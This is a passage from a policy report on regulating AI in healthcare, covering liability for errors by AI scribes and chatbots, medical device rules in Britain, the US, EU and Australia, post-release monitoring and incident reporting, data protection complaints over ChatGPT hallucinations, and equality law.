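Many professional bodies reply that responsibility must stay with the person who decides. The American Nurses Association describes nurses as the final accountable decision-makers, and a critic of Utah's renewals pilot told Nolan (2026) that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". One practical reason is that only the clinician has met the patient and could notice that a note describes someone else. A doctor who knew that the supplier would pay for every mistake might read less carefully. Courts have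 similarly held lawyers responsible for invented cases in their filings, which is fair because those errors are easy to check.

The warfarin case shows how the two positions can be combined. A GP who knows that the patient has had diarrhoea and vomiting can be expected to question a higher dose, since illness often changes the drug's effect, but not to know that the software mishandles recent blood tests. The professional could therefore be liable for errors that a careful check would have caught, the supplier for faults that it would have missed, and the employer for a workload that made a careful check impossible. Experiments with planted errors could help courts decide which errors a careful check would catch, although evidence that most doctors miss an error does not by itself prove that missing it is reasonable.

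Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed in September 2026 that contracts between suppliers and healthcare providers set out which risks each will control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after a product goes into use, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Sarah Townley of the Medical Protection Society welcomed this but told Healthcare Management that the commission should have made specific recommendations on product liability law. The commission's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) are only advice, and the government has promised a separate response.

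In Utah, Doctronic has accepted liability voluntarily. One of its physicians remains the named prescriber even in the later phases, when the AI decides alone. A commentator told Drug Topics (2026) that the company and its physicians had acknowledged liability for any problems. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, is more cautious in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), because no court has yet decided whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor. Nolla's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) leaves physically harmed patients free to use any legal remedy it does not expressly waive.

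## Medical device regulation before and after release

A court can compensate a patient only after the harm has happened. Medical device law is a government's main way to make suppliers show that a product is safe before release, and to keep checking it afterwards. But the law covers a product only if the supplier intends it for a medical purpose. Many AI scribes and general chatbots have no such purpose in law, even though doctors and patients base medical decisions on the text these tools produce.

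### When software becomes a medical device

British law defines a medical device as an instrument, software or other article intended for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. A product's intended purpose depends largely on what the supplier says in the labelling, instructions for use and promotional material, including websites and adverts. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) applies this test to AI scribes. Software is not a device merely because it is used in a hospital or built on a language model. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product from medical device law if the supplier makes medical claims elsewhere.

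Under this test, a product can carry serious risks and still not be a device. A great many people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, but OpenAI sells it as a general assistant, and in the MHRA's view misuse by users does not in itself give a product a new intended purpose. The MHRA takes the same view of unintended outputs, so an AI scribe that invents a diagnosis does not become a diagnostic device by doing so. The MHRA does expect suppliers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way they present a product. By that standard, ChatGPT Health is harder to classify than ChatGPT, although OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

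Who checks a medical device depends on its class. For most Class I devices, the supplier declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. Devices in Class IIa and above must be certified by an independent organisation known as an approved body. Software falls into Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", for example by giving a diagnosis itself or by supplying decisive information for one. Most other software that counts as a device is Class I.

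### The British ruling on AI scribes

NHS policy on scribes has changed twice in little more than a year. In April 2025, NHS England expected scribes that summarise consultations to be registered as at least Class I devices, and a notice of October 2025 in the NHS's *Latest news* on digital regulation made this a condition of joining its supplier register. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published its own guidance. The same day, a joint letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), told NHS bodies to ensure that their scribe has the right certification "where applicable". Some press reports that August went further and said that no scribe is regulated. That is wrong, as the MHRA's nine worked examples show:

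| What the supplier offers | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| A transcript of a consultation | No |
| A summary of a consultation | No |
| Details sorted into medication or problem lists for a clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggested clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| A draft letter or discharge summary that also uses the patient's record | No |
| A summary with optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
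| An ordinary summary, advertised as guiding diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| Notes filed and follow-up tests ordered without a clinician's review | Yes |
| A report with suggested diagnoses drawn from dictation and test results | Yes |

The second and seventh products have the same function and differ only in their advertising. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects to this, arguing that a summary already involves judgement about what matters, so a scribe whose notes inform treatment provides decision support "in all but name". Tests by Fox and colleagues give this argument some support, because one scribe repeatedly left out the doctor's working diagnosis, which could mislead the next doctor as badly as a wrong suggestion.

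The line between copying and inferring may also be hard to maintain. A coding tool stays outside device law only if it matches terms that somebody said. But the Augnito researchers accepted reasonable clinical inferences in notes, and a supplier that builds its product to make such inferences about diagnoses could be selling a device.

The industry body techUK takes the opposite view in *Ambient voice technology regulation*, which describes most scribes as administrative tools and device status for them as a cautious interim position. The government had complained in September 2025, in *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, that regulatory uncertainty was holding the technology back. There is also a practical argument for a narrow definition, since word processors and email would count as devices if the definition covered all software that produces text informing a clinical decision.

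Tortus, the scribe supplier behind the most cited error rate, argues in *How to buy AVT* (2026) that NHS buyers must now do checks they could once leave to the regulator and an outside auditor. This overstates the change for Class I scribes, because their suppliers had always declared compliance themselves. The greater loss is in oversight after release. Suppliers of medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, as Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* explains. The supplier of a scribe that only summarises now has neither duty under device law, although NHS bodies remain responsible for using it safely.

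Doctors and patient advocates quoted in the BMJ's *AI scribes* were dismayed that the ruling relies on doctors to judge products they have not been trained to assess. Some experts also worry about audio compression, in which the software discards sound it treats as inessential before transcribing the rest.

### The United States, the European Union and Australia

| | Scribe that only transcribes and summarises | Tool that suggests a diagnosis to a clinician |
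|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Not a device | Device, Class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis |
| United States | Generally outside device law | Outside device law if it meets four conditions |
| European Union | Usually not a device | Device, Class IIa or higher |
| Australia | Not a device | Device, but some tools are exempt from registration |

US law excludes software for administrative support and some software for patient records from medical device regulation. It also excludes decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or with material such as guidelines, and it must give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

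In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions. It had previously treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Suppliers therefore don't have to add worse alternatives to a correct answer. But a busy doctor who sees only one recommendation has less to compare it with, and a language model can write a convincing rationale for a wrong recommendation. Citations to a guideline would meet the fourth condition better than an explanation the model generates itself.

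The exclusion does not cover advice to patients, but general chatbots still fall outside the FDA's review. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers these chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health, according to MedTech Dive.

EU medical device rules put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The EU AI Act adds separate duties. The device rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so the maker of a tool that suggests treatments without diagnosing anything might be able to declare its own compliance in England but need outside certification in Belfast. Australia exempts some decision support software for professionals from registration, on conditions similar to the American ones, but suppliers must still meet safety standards and report adverse events.

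### What tests before release can show

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a pilot programme in which suppliers and regulators try out ways of testing AI devices. Its February 2025 workshop considered where hallucinations matter most. Some participants proposed three tiers:

- "no-go areas", where an error could be so severe that a model should never act without human oversight
- "caution zones", such as clinical documentation and summaries, where a model can work under close supervision
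- "safe zones", such as administrative support, help with clinical research and patient engagement.

These tiers do not match the law that followed. Summaries are in the middle tier, yet most scribes that produce them now fall outside device regulation. This is not strictly a contradiction, because the tiers are based on risk and the law on a product's purpose, and the MHRA did not adopt the tiers as policy. The third tier seems too lenient, because "patient engagement" could include a chatbot that tells people whether to see a doctor, and patients are the users least able to spot a wrong answer.

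The workshop used SmartGuideline, AutoMedica's tool for answering clinicians' questions, as its case study in retrieval-augmented generation. The developer of such a tool splits trusted documents into passages and indexes them, so that the software can find the passages closest to a question and add them to the prompt. Each stage can fail; for example, the search might return an adult dose when the patient is a child, or the model might misread the right passage.

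AutoMedica's library contains guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), patient leaflets and some entries from the British National Formulary, the standard drug reference. The company stores them in a knowledge graph, a database that records how items relate to one another.

As the first section described, SmartGuideline gave no major hallucinations in 333 tests but wrongly withheld 35 answers, while plain GPT-4o gave six major hallucinations in 80 tests and withheld none. A count of zero does not prove a rate of zero. If the true rate of major hallucinations were p, the chance of 333 answers without one would be:

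(1 − p)³³³

This chance drops below 5% once p passes about 0.9%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only rates above 0.9%. If doctors asked the tool 100,000 questions a year, it could still give nearly 900 answers that might mislead a clinician. Dividing three by the number of tests without a failure gives about the same limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such tests.

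The figure for GPT-4o is even less precise, since six in 80 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 16%. Even so, the difference between the two tools is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether SmartGuideline is safer overall depends on how harmful a major hallucination is compared with a wrongly withheld answer. Suppose it is k times as harmful. Over 100 questions, GPT-4o does 7.5 × k units of harm and SmartGuideline does 10.5, so SmartGuideline is safer if k is more than 1.4. If SmartGuideline's true hallucination rate were as high as 0.9%, k would need to be more than 1.6. Misleading a doctor about treatment is surely more than 1.6 times as harmful as making the doctor open the guideline.

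The same calculation would give a different result for an AI scribe. Doctors can see SmartGuideline's omissions because it reports that it lacks the information, whereas a scribe can leave out a patient's fainting with no sign that anything is missing. Workshop participants thought such omissions could do at least as much harm as hallucinations, and suggested that suppliers publish the rates of both, along with the conditions that make each more likely.

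### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's digital health advisory committee first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices, and met again a year later on digital mental health. In August 2026 the agency published a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA states on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper is not binding, and it takes no position on whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

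FDA guidance on generative AI-enabled medical devices may take a long time. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came only years later.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices starts by placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how far the software directs or takes action. It may give general information, push the user towards a specific action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reproduces several of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical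 Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department ranks high, although it is only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. It might also rate the consequences higher when the user is a patient, who cannot check the answer. This is sounder than treating patient engagement as low-risk. The agency would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do.

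Covington notes that the grid does not define which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part requires, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I to III. A supplier could therefore place its product correctly on the grid and still not know which tests to run.

### Testing software as if it were a clinician

A generative device can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs, so nobody can test them all. The medical profession has the same problem with doctors, so it tests a sample of their knowledge and skills, then supervises them in practice. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach, adapted to device law.

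The first stage would be benchmarking, meaning many automated or written tests on the product as users will receive it. Testing the base model alone would not be enough. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups. The safety group covers recognising emergencies, staying within the product's scope and admitting uncertainty. The clinical proficiency group covers medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication. The third group covers consistency when a question is repeated or reworded, and performance across demographic groups, including speakers of different dialects and people with different levels of literacy. The fourth group has one element, which applies to software that carries out tasks by itself.

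Two details fit evidence from earlier sections. Refusing too many questions or sending every patient to hospital would count as a failure, so a supplier could not pass by making its product say as little as possible. A test of accents would require audio, which would catch transcription gaps that a written counterfactual test misses. But the list has no separate element for hallucination. A false statement could count against a product under knowledge, uncertainty or consistency, and a regulator that wanted a single hallucination rate would have to define it first.

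The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. In rising order of rigour, they are:

- running the product on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care with the output hidden from staff
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. This may be too lenient for advice tools aimed at the public. In the Oxford study, chatbots that named a relevant condition in most written scenarios did not help real users name one. Tests with actors who have learned a set of symptoms might not reveal this problem either, because the actors know which details matter.

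When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes, since the median clinician makes mistakes that a panel would correct. Another language model could grade the answers, provided it is independent of both the supplier and the developer of the base model. This would make thousands of tests practical, but even an independent model could share the product's weaknesses and miss its errors.

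### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include rerunning the original tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours exchanging studies before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring covers the product people are using. Innolitics stands to gain from more devices reaching the market, but statistics partly support its argument. If a tool makes a major error in one answer per thousand, a test of 333 answers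 has a 72% chance of finding none (0.999³³³).

Monitoring does not find that error quickly either. Suppose the tool gives 10,000 answers a week and clinicians review a random 300 of them. They have only a 26% chance of seeing a major error in the first week and about a 70% chance within four weeks, when the tool will have made around 40. A supplier could review more answers, but patients would still bear some risk from errors that a longer study before release might have caught, and that risk is easier to justify for a tool that assesses rashes than for one that assesses strokes.

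Oversight after release also depends on suppliers doing the monitoring. Owens told MedTech Dive that suppliers ought to keep their products working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". The device industry association AdvaMed, responding to an earlier FDA request in 2025, opposed universal requirements and warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" rules could undermine safety and innovation, according to the same outlet. If the FDA eased testing before release and the industry kept monitoring light, the public would have less evidence at both stages.

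The United States is already trying something similar on a small scale with a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts selected digital health companies from authorisation before release while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Files on base models

Suppliers often know little about the base model inside their product, and the model's developer can update it without asking them. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily file information about a model, which the agency would keep confidential. The file might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups and how the developer announces updates. With the developer's permission, a supplier could then refer to the file when applying for clearance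 for its product. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the files that makers of drug capsules submit to the FDA to protect their recipes.

Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that a file would not mean the model was approved, and that the supplier would still have to prove that its own device is safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer whose model already sells well to hospitals has little to gain from listing the model's failures. Device makers could create an incentive by choosing only models with a file, but that would take a lot of coordination.

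Updates are a more urgent problem. US law lets a supplier agree a plan with the FDA in advance for specified changes, so it does not need a new application for each one. That works when the supplier controls the timing, but if the base model's developer makes the change, the supplier may not know about it. Innolitics proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests every night to detect such changes. Contracts that fix the model version would also help, for as long as the developer keeps that version available.

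### Responses to the FDA

The consultation closed on 19 October with more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing healthcare providers said developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The Medical Protection Society has raised the same dispute in Britain, but over how the courts assign responsibility rather than the regulator.

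The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports the grid, calling it "a meaningful conceptual advance," but asks the FDA to refine it. The Chamber also insists that the FDA not apply the term "device" to software outside the legal definition. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lenient could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device makers and developers of base models, who would gain from a narrow definition.

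The wait for clearer rules may already be pushing suppliers towards the products that regulators examine least. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies stick to administrative tools that do not trigger device rules, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Patient groups want the FDA to regulate more products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, called for more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

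It is unclear how many generative AI devices the FDA has cleared. The government told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics points to UpDoc, a tool for following up patients between visits, whose language model function the FDA cleared in December 2025. The government and Innolitics may be counting differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the FDA may not regard the model as the part that makes medical decisions.

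### Staged authorisation in Britain

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reached a similar conclusion about monitoring. The MHRA set up the commission in September 2025, and the commission published 44 recommendations a year later. Its central proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display. A new model would first go to a limited number of healthcare providers, under close supervision and tight restrictions. If it proved safe there, the supplier could apply for fuller authorisation.

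The plan has the same logic as Utah's prescribing pilots, with the regulator in charge of each step. It could also show what happens when real staff use the tool on real patients, which tests on written cases cannot. As in Utah, much would depend on how many cases each stage includes and what happens after a major update. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, says the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely on a large scale.

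The commission found that suppliers themselves classify many AI devices as Class I, so regulators have a limited understanding of the risks, according to HTN. It recommends more scrutiny of some of these products before use, a clearer definition of a medical device, and a way for the MHRA to approve planned changes in advance. It also treats fairness between groups as part of a device's safety and performance, and proposes fines for suppliers that break the law.

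These proposals have public support, at least among respondents to research for the commission, 73% of whom disagreed that current regulation is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. People who answer such surveys may be more worried than most.

The government has promised a formal response, but stronger powers and a new definition would normally need legislation. Until then, the July guidance applies. Under that guidance, a scribe that only writes summaries is not a medical device, so it would not need an L-plate.

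### What counts as an incident

Once a device is on sale, regulators rely heavily on reports of problems. In Britain, patients and staff can report these through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and suppliers use a separate online system, MORE. The Yellow Card scheme covers software and AI as well as drugs, but workshop participants thought many clinicians do not know this.

British rules, tightened in June 2025, require suppliers to report serious incidents. A serious incident is a malfunction, misleading instruction or similar fault that led, or might have led, to a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Suppliers usually have 15 days to report, but less time for deaths and public health threats. The rules also cover indirect harm, which matters for software because an error such as a false allergy harms a patient only if a doctor acts on it.

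American suppliers have 30 days in most cases to report a death or serious injury linked to a device, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that hurt no one.

These definitions suit a device that stops working, such as a pump, better than a model that is occasionally wrong. Suppose a scribe that does count as a device adds a false aspirin allergy to a patient's note. If a hospital later withholds aspirin from that patient during a heart attack, the supplier has a serious incident to report, provided someone traces the entry to the software. If the doctor deletes the allergy before signing the note, the error might still qualify, because it could have led to serious harm. But the doctor has already fixed the problem and has little reason to fill in a form, so the supplier may never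 hear of it.

Demographic bias is even less likely to appear in these reports, because only a comparison of many records would show it. If a woman's summary mentions "health complications" where a man's would list his illnesses, neither she nor her doctor has any way of knowing, and her record alone would not look like an incident.

It would help to report error rates as well as individual events. Workshop participants wanted checks on hallucination rates to continue after approval, and the commission wants a process for suppliers to report declining performance. The samples would have to be large enough to detect a change. If a product was approved with errors in 1% of notes and the true rate has since doubled, a review of 1,000 notes should find about 20 faulty ones instead of ten, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. A review of 100 notes would find about two instead of one,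 and the supplier could conclude almost nothing from that.

The commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. A search may find nothing about a scribe that is not a device, because its supplier has no duty to report to the MHRA and hospitals log errors in their own systems. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, may fill part of the gap. According to Mills & Reeve, it announced an investigation into AI scribes on 6 August 2026. The investigation will focus on their use in hospitals, where HSSIB wrote in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI* that the safety implications are "not fully understood". HSSIB can recommend changes but cannot order a supplier to make them.

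## Data protection, equality and AI law

An AI scribe that falls outside medical device law still handles personal data, and the hospital that uses it must treat patients equally. The laws that impose these duties mostly bind the deployer, but the supplier or the developer of the base model controls the software.

### The accuracy principle and the right to correction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after Brexit, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The standard depends on what the data are for, so a wrong dose in a medical record matters more than a wrong middle name on a mailing list. The duty applies even if nobody complains, so a hospital that knew its AI scribe had added false allergies to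 patients' notes and still filed the notes unchecked could be in breach before any patient noticed.

Someone who finds an error can ask the organisation to correct it, or to complete an incomplete record. The organisation normally has a month to respond. While it checks a disputed entry, the person can ask it to stop using the data for most purposes. After making a correction, it must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A GP practice that deletes a false aspirin allergy should therefore tell the hospital that received it in a referral letter. People can sue for compensation if a breach causes them damage or distress.

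Opinions are harder to correct than facts. Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator lets a doctor keep a diagnosis on file after it has proved wrong, because the record correctly shows what the doctor believed at the time. This doesn't apply to an invented diagnosis, such as the diabetes in the London man's file, because no doctor ever believed it. But once a clinician has signed a note, everything in it looks like the clinician's own view, and the patient may need the recording or the first draft to prove otherwise.

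British police forces follow similar rules under a separate part of the law, which also requires them to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. If a force has to keep a false statement as evidence, it must restrict how the statement is used instead of changing it.

### Falsehoods inside a model

A hospital can search a patient's file for "penicillin" and delete a false line, but a language model has no single line to delete because training spreads what it learns about a person across billions of numbers that also shape its other answers. Researchers have developed ways to change a single fact in a model, but the change may not hold when someone words the question differently, and it can alter the model's answers about related facts.

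The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from the Data Protection Commission, Ireland's data protection authority, describes a complaint from someone who had asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all the personal data used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training text has no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, and found no instance of the complainant's email address, but such a search would miss other mentions. It agreed to filter the person's verified data out of future training, but this did not change existing models. The complainant was still dissatisfied in October 2024 but did not answer the commission's final letter, and the commission treated the case as resolved.

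That complaint concerned access to data and the right to object, not accuracy. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities did examine accuracy, and in May 2026 they published their findings on the versions of ChatGPT in use in 2023. The OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not warned users enough about false statements and, until recently, had never assessed the accuracy of personal information in ChatGPT's answers.

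OpenAI now handles correction requests in two ways. ChatGPT can search the web and answer from current pages about the person, and OpenAI can block specific details about a public figure from its answers. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. Alberta and British Columbia did not, but their objection was that OpenAI had no valid consent to use data scraped from websites.

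Web search and blocking both leave the model unchanged. Searching helps little when no accurate page about a private person exists, and blocking stops the false answer without supplying the true one. Both are features of ChatGPT, so a hospital product built on the same base model would lack them unless the supplier added something similar.

Removing someone's data from training could make hallucinations about them more likely. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it now masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in much of its training text. This protects privacy, but if a model is trained on less information about a person, any answer it gives about them relies more on guesswork. Developers can protect both privacy and accuracy only if they also train the model to respond that it lacks the information.

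### The complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian campaign group noyb has brought two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a person's date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. Kalai and colleagues used birthdays as an example to explain hallucination.

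In a second, far more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and gone to prison. The answer mixed these inventions with details that resembled his real life. In a complaint to Norway's regulator in March 2025, noyb (2025) argued that OpenAI had broken the accuracy principle. The group asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop producing inaccurate results.

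ChatGPT stopped repeating the false murder story about Holmen once it began searching the web for information about people. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports that Holmen and noyb still fear that the false information remains in the model. It may never have been stored there. If the model had learned almost nothing about Holmen, it could have generated the murder claims as it wrote, and OpenAI would have nothing to delete if ordered to remove them. An order to stop the model from producing such statements makes more technical sense, although OpenAI could comply by blocking the output.

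The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023 and published its findings in *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes personal data to train a model, not to supply facts about people, but said that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate anyway. It wanted OpenAI to tell users explicitly that these answers may be biased or made up. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that such warnings help but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

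The taskforce also noted that OpenAI steers people towards erasing their data when correcting it is technically too difficult, according to *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, from the compliance news site GRIP. Correction and erasure are separate legal rights, and erasure does little for someone who wants ChatGPT to show their correct birthday. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, adds that OpenAI has to prove that its safeguards work. However, the taskforce's views are preliminary and not binding.

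Only one European regulator has fined OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch, and a court has since annulled the fine. Italy's authority, the Garante, imposed the €15 million penalty in November 2024 for breaches that included training without a proper legal basis. The fine did not cover hallucination. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, explains that the Garante considered the accuracy breach ongoing in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin office as its EU base. That made the Irish regulator the lead authority, so the Garante sent it the accuracy file and kept only the breaches it considered finished.

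In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have sent the whole case to the new lead authority in Ireland. The court reasoned that a regulator that has not yet reached a final decision must hand over its case when the lead authority changes, whether the breach is continuing or over. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the Dublin office existed, in which case nobody could punish it. That gap should not affect the accuracy issue, because the Garante had already passed it on as a continuing breach.

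Both noyb complaints have ended up in Ireland too. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian complaint reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025 and was still pending late that year. The Norwegian complaint was pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing, according to noyb. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that no other European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026. It adds that regulators achieved a good deal without fines. For example, within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of having their data used for training.

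The first legal question is whether a hallucinated statement about a real person is personal data at all. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), suggest that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A story in which Holmen fights a dragon would presumably not count. The doubt hardly arises in a medical record or a council file, where every line appears as fact. A patient with a false diagnosis on file therefore has a much clearer right to correction than Holmen does, and the hospital can correct the file.

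### Ontario's guidance on AI scribes

Ontario's privacy commissioner applied these principles to AI scribes in guidance published on 28 January 2026. The guidance covers tools that summarise patient visits, including those that also write referral letters and messages to patients, according to DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians*. Healthcare providers should assess the privacy risks before adopting a scribe, and they remain responsible for what it writes. A companion checklist, summarised in Torkin Manes' *Responsible Use of AI Scribes in the Health Care Sector*, includes reviewing notes for accuracy, letting patients see and correct their records, monitoring the tool for bias and keeping the ability to switch it off.

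The commissioner aligned the guidance with principles written jointly with the Ontario Human Rights Commission, as Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner publishes new guidance for AI scribes in healthcare sector* reports. A provider that follows the guidance therefore has to look for false statements and unequal treatment in the same review. This is sensible because checking notes against recordings can reveal both.

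Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes* notes that neither the guidance nor similar advice British Columbia published on the same day is binding. Ontario's health privacy law, which is binding, requires providers to take reasonable steps to keep records as accurate, complete and up to date as their purpose requires. Patients can ask for corrections, but a provider may refuse to change a professional opinion given in good faith. As in Britain, this exception could allow a provider to keep a sentence that software invented if a doctor had signed it.

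### Equality law

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule under that section covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning any automated or manual tool that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

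The rule was written with formulas in mind, such as kidney function equations that once adjusted the result for Black patients. A language model has no separate field for race, but it might read "58-year-old Black woman" in a note or infer the patient's race from a name. A provider could reasonably treat any model that reads whole notes as using all six traits, but it could also overlook the model because nobody had listed race as an input. Stigmatising language is even harder to fit under the rule, because a sceptical phrase about a patient's pain is not a measure of race, even if doctors use it more often about Black patients. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply here.

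It is also unclear whether the rule covers AI scribes. The US health department said the rule does not cover tools for administrative work such as billing and scheduling, and a supplier could argue that note-taking is also administrative.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place. A transgender patient would now find it harder to use the rule against a model that recommends mental health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, as GPT-5 did. Enforcement has also weakened, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has unintended unequal effects. Most bias in language models is of this kind. Patients cannot easily bring such cases themselves, because the Supreme Court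 ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over unintended racial effects under the civil rights statute that section 1557 relies on for race.

Britain's public sector equality duty, set out in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity whenever they exercise their functions. The leading case on software is *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court had no clear proof that the software was biased, but it found that the force had breached the duty because it never took reasonable steps to check.

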